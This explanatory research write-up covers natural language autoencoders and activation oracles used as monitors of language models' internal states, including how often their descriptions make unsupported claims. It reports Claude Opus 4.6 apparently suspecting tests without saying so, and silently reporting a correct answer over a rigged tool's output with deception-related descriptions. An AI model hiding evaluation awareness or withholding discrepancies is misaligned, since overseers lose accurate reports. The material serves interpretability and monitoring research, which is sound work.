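### More information and more unsupported claims

For a verbalizer, the simplest outside evidence is the text that produced the activation. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and, during training, measured how much useful information the descriptions contained and how well the original text supported them. For the first measure, they gave a language model only the description and asked it about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense. For the second, they had the same language model split each description into claims and compare each claim with the text.

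Both useful information and unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. The hardest questions, such as who lent a book to whom, came from pairs of similar texts with different answers. The language model was at chance on these without a description. Given the right description, it gave the correct answer a typical probability of 60% to 67% at the start of reinforcement learning and 68% to 82% later.

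An index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the reconstruction score (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96). Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes the unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues leave open whether reconstruction can improve without an increase in unsupported claims.

The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models show the same combination:

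| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims the text did not support or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even when it is mostly false. In one example, the text gave a performer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly reported that the last clause gave someone's real name, but the three names it offered were all wrong. A reader could use the description to answer questions about the topic, but not about the man.

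A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. For example, the target model might have inferred that a user speaks Russian when the text never mentions it, and this test would count a correct report of that inference as unsupported. The test did exclude predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation. The three wrong names probably weren't inferences, though.

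### Information that squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also found that the usual training objective gives no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors of length 1:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

A description that identifies the activation as horizontal rules out two of the four vectors, leaving (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The reconstructor guesses a vector u of length 1, and its squared error for an activation h is 2 − 2(h·u). The h·u terms for the two remaining vectors cancel, so the average error is 2 whatever the guess. Without the description, the average over all four vectors is also 2, so including the word "horizontal" does not reduce the average error.

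In general, the lowest average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the length of the average of all activations that fit the description. Information that leaves this average unchanged cannot lower this minimum error.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 turns it into (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0). Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), which moves the estimate to (0.91, 0) and cuts the error to 0.008.

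Flow-NLA adds up this benefit over many noise levels. In the example, the total averages about ln 2, the information gained by narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two.

The table compares the two methods when Lek and colleagues trained both themselves:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
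|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions also had fewer writing defects. They were slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen or Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly better for Gemma.

This is a real improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. The four-vector example doesn't explain the improvement, because it shows true information going unrewarded, not false information being rewarded. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording. The objective was also not the only difference in the comparison, since Flow-NLA scored descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the current one.

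### Identifying an activation without getting the details right

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï separates two abilities that a reconstruction score combines. Identification means telling which activation a description belongs to. Discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false one.

To test whether the descriptions identified the right conversations, he compared each of 40 descriptions with eight descriptions of other conversations. The NLA's reconstructor converted every description into an activation, and the correct description produced the activation closest to the true one in all 320 comparisons.

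To test discrimination, he had another language model falsify one claim in each description and keep nearly all of the wording. In one case, a user's interest in trademark law became one in copyright law. The original description beat these versions only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Falsifying two or four claims gave similar results. The altered descriptions still matched the right activation out of 40 candidates about 95% of the time, as the originals did.

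The reconstruction error depended more on the wording than on whether the claims were true. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by an average of 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a false claim did.

The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations and a single NLA, and its 95% interval of 47% to 73% is compatible with anything from no discrimination to a moderate amount. Random word swaps scored between 48% and 51%, so the higher score may reflect a weak preference for true claims.

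The test also assumes that the NLA's original descriptions were true. That is doubtful, since Lek and colleagues found support for only about 7% of the claims made by the released NLA for the same target model. If the original claim was already false, the test compares two false claims and should come out at 50%. Suppose only a fifth of the altered claims had been true. A scorer that always recognised those and guessed on the rest would get

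0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is almost exactly the observed result. The experiment may therefore understate how well the reconstructor discriminates. On the other hand, the scorer had the true activation to compare against, and a human reader of the description does not. A repeat of the experiment should start from claims that someone has checked against the conversation.

### Evidence in favour of NLA descriptions

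Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several results that support their method, mostly from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, they deleted claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any particular claim.

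This result is compatible with the near-chance score for discrimination. Deleting a claim removes all of its content, while changing "trademark" to "copyright" leaves the general subject in place. Broad claims are also more often true, and they probably give the reconstructor more information, so breadth could explain some of the difference between true and false claims. Comparing true and false claims of equal breadth would show whether it does.

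The researchers also edited descriptions to change the target model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time, though some completions were garbled.

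Adding a "mouse" direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, although the edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers. The setup was fragile, and the original behaviour was hard to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

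These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into changes with roughly the right meaning. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, because a researcher could edit a false description in the same way and still get a direction that affects the model.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

The most important claims about a model often cannot be checked against its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it never said so. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower it and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too.

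1. They compared evaluations with ordinary use. Descriptions mentioned testing in 4% of a sample of ordinary coding sessions, and both sessions concerned were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text.
2. They added a vector to the model's activations that pushed it towards or away from the idea of being tested. The NLA measurement moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried.
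3. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measurement fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be chance.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to suspicion. But realistic prompts also read less like tests, so text inversion could produce the first and third results. Text inversion is less likely to explain the second result, because that experiment did not change the prompts. In that case, the verbalizer may have been detecting the added vector itself.

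The percentages don't show how strongly the model suspects a test. The researchers examined 50 positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description mentioned testing. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false mention, the method would count

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

or 39% of transcripts. Examining 10 positions would give about 10%. The figures are useful for comparing conditions measured in the same way, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them.

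### Can repetition come from the prior?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it appears in the NLA's output at several token positions. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims repeated across positions were more often true.

Repetition can also come from the prior. Zhang and Turner's verbalizer at first added a line about Carthage to every description, and that line would have passed a repetition test. More realistically, neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so the verbalizer may make the same wrong guess each time. For a text about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific source that the text did not name. Any position that conveys "Joseon records" could prompt the same guess.

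Suppose a claim is twice as likely to appear in a description if it is true than if it is false. Ten independent appearances would multiply the odds that it is true by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten came from one shared guess, they would multiply the odds by only 2. The real multiplier lies between these and can't be calculated from the number of repetitions alone.

A researcher can estimate how readily a method's prior produces a claim by counting how often the method repeats that claim for similar texts where it is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something close to this when an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.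 A habit of mentioning Russian would not produce this pattern.

The repeated claim also led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, where the verbalizer's prior could not have put them.

### Calibrating an oracle's answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their activation oracles could be confidently wrong. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

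An oracle is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The earlier oracle that favoured "no" was badly calibrated, although its scores ranked true cases above false ones fairly well. A researcher can correct this with questions whose answers are known. If "yes" is right in 70% of the cases where the oracle gives it a probability of 10%, the researcher should report 70% instead.

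The correction holds only for similar questions with a similar share of "yes" answers. Suppose half of the calibration questions had the answer "yes", but the property occurs in only 5% of the cases that matter. The 70% corresponds to odds of 7:3, so the oracle's score favours "yes" by a factor of 7/3. Applying this to the new starting odds of 1:19 gives

7/3 × 1/19 = 0.12

which is a probability of 11%. The wording should stay the same as well, because rewording a question can shift an oracle's scores.

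An oracle can be well calibrated without using the activation. If it always gave "yes" a probability of 50%, it would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. The control without activations is therefore still necessary.

Someone who needs a yes-or-no alarm also has to choose a threshold. Denamganaï proposes setting it so that 1% of control cases trigger a false alarm, but at that rate a search over many activations can still produce many false alarms.

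Questions about a model's hidden beliefs usually have no known answers to calibrate against. Researchers can create some by planting features in a model, such as a secret word, but an oracle calibrated on secret words may not be calibrated on suspicion or intent.

### Accepting a theme without accepting the details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for their themes rather than their details. A theme can still be wrong, so it needs its own test. The following procedure treats a description as a list of claims and accepts only as much detail as the evidence supports.

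1. List the claims from broad to specific. For the Korean text, they might be "historical records", "the Joseon dynasty", "King Jungjong" and the title of a source.
2. Check each claim against the text where possible. If the text doesn't mention the source, the claim that it does is false. The model might still have been thinking of the source, so that possibility remains open.
3. Give each remaining claim a rival that is just as specific, such as another dynasty or another king. Comparing "King Jungjong" with "a cooking recipe" would test only the theme.
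4. Run the verbalizer on similar texts for which the rival is true, and count how often it makes the original claim anyway.
5. Work out what the target model should do if the claim is true and its rival is false, then test it by changing the prompt, asking a further question or using a method with a different prior.
6. Report the most specific claim that passed, and list the more specific ones as untested or unsupported.

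Suppose "the Joseon dynasty" appears in 18 of 20 descriptions of texts about that dynasty and in 1 of 20 descriptions of texts about other dynasties. A mention then favours the claim by 18 to 1. Suppose "King Jungjong" appears in 6 of 20 descriptions when the text is about him and in 5 of 20 when it is about another Joseon king. A mention of him favours the claim by only 1.2 to 1. The researcher can accept the dynasty and should leave the king open, even if every description names him with the same fluency. (Twenty descriptions give only rough rates, so a close decision would need more.)

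An investigation by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how the last steps can work. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers then traced which sparse autoencoder features contributed to the answer and found that features for numbers ending in 91 had been active while the model read the problem.

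The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the position where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive anyone.
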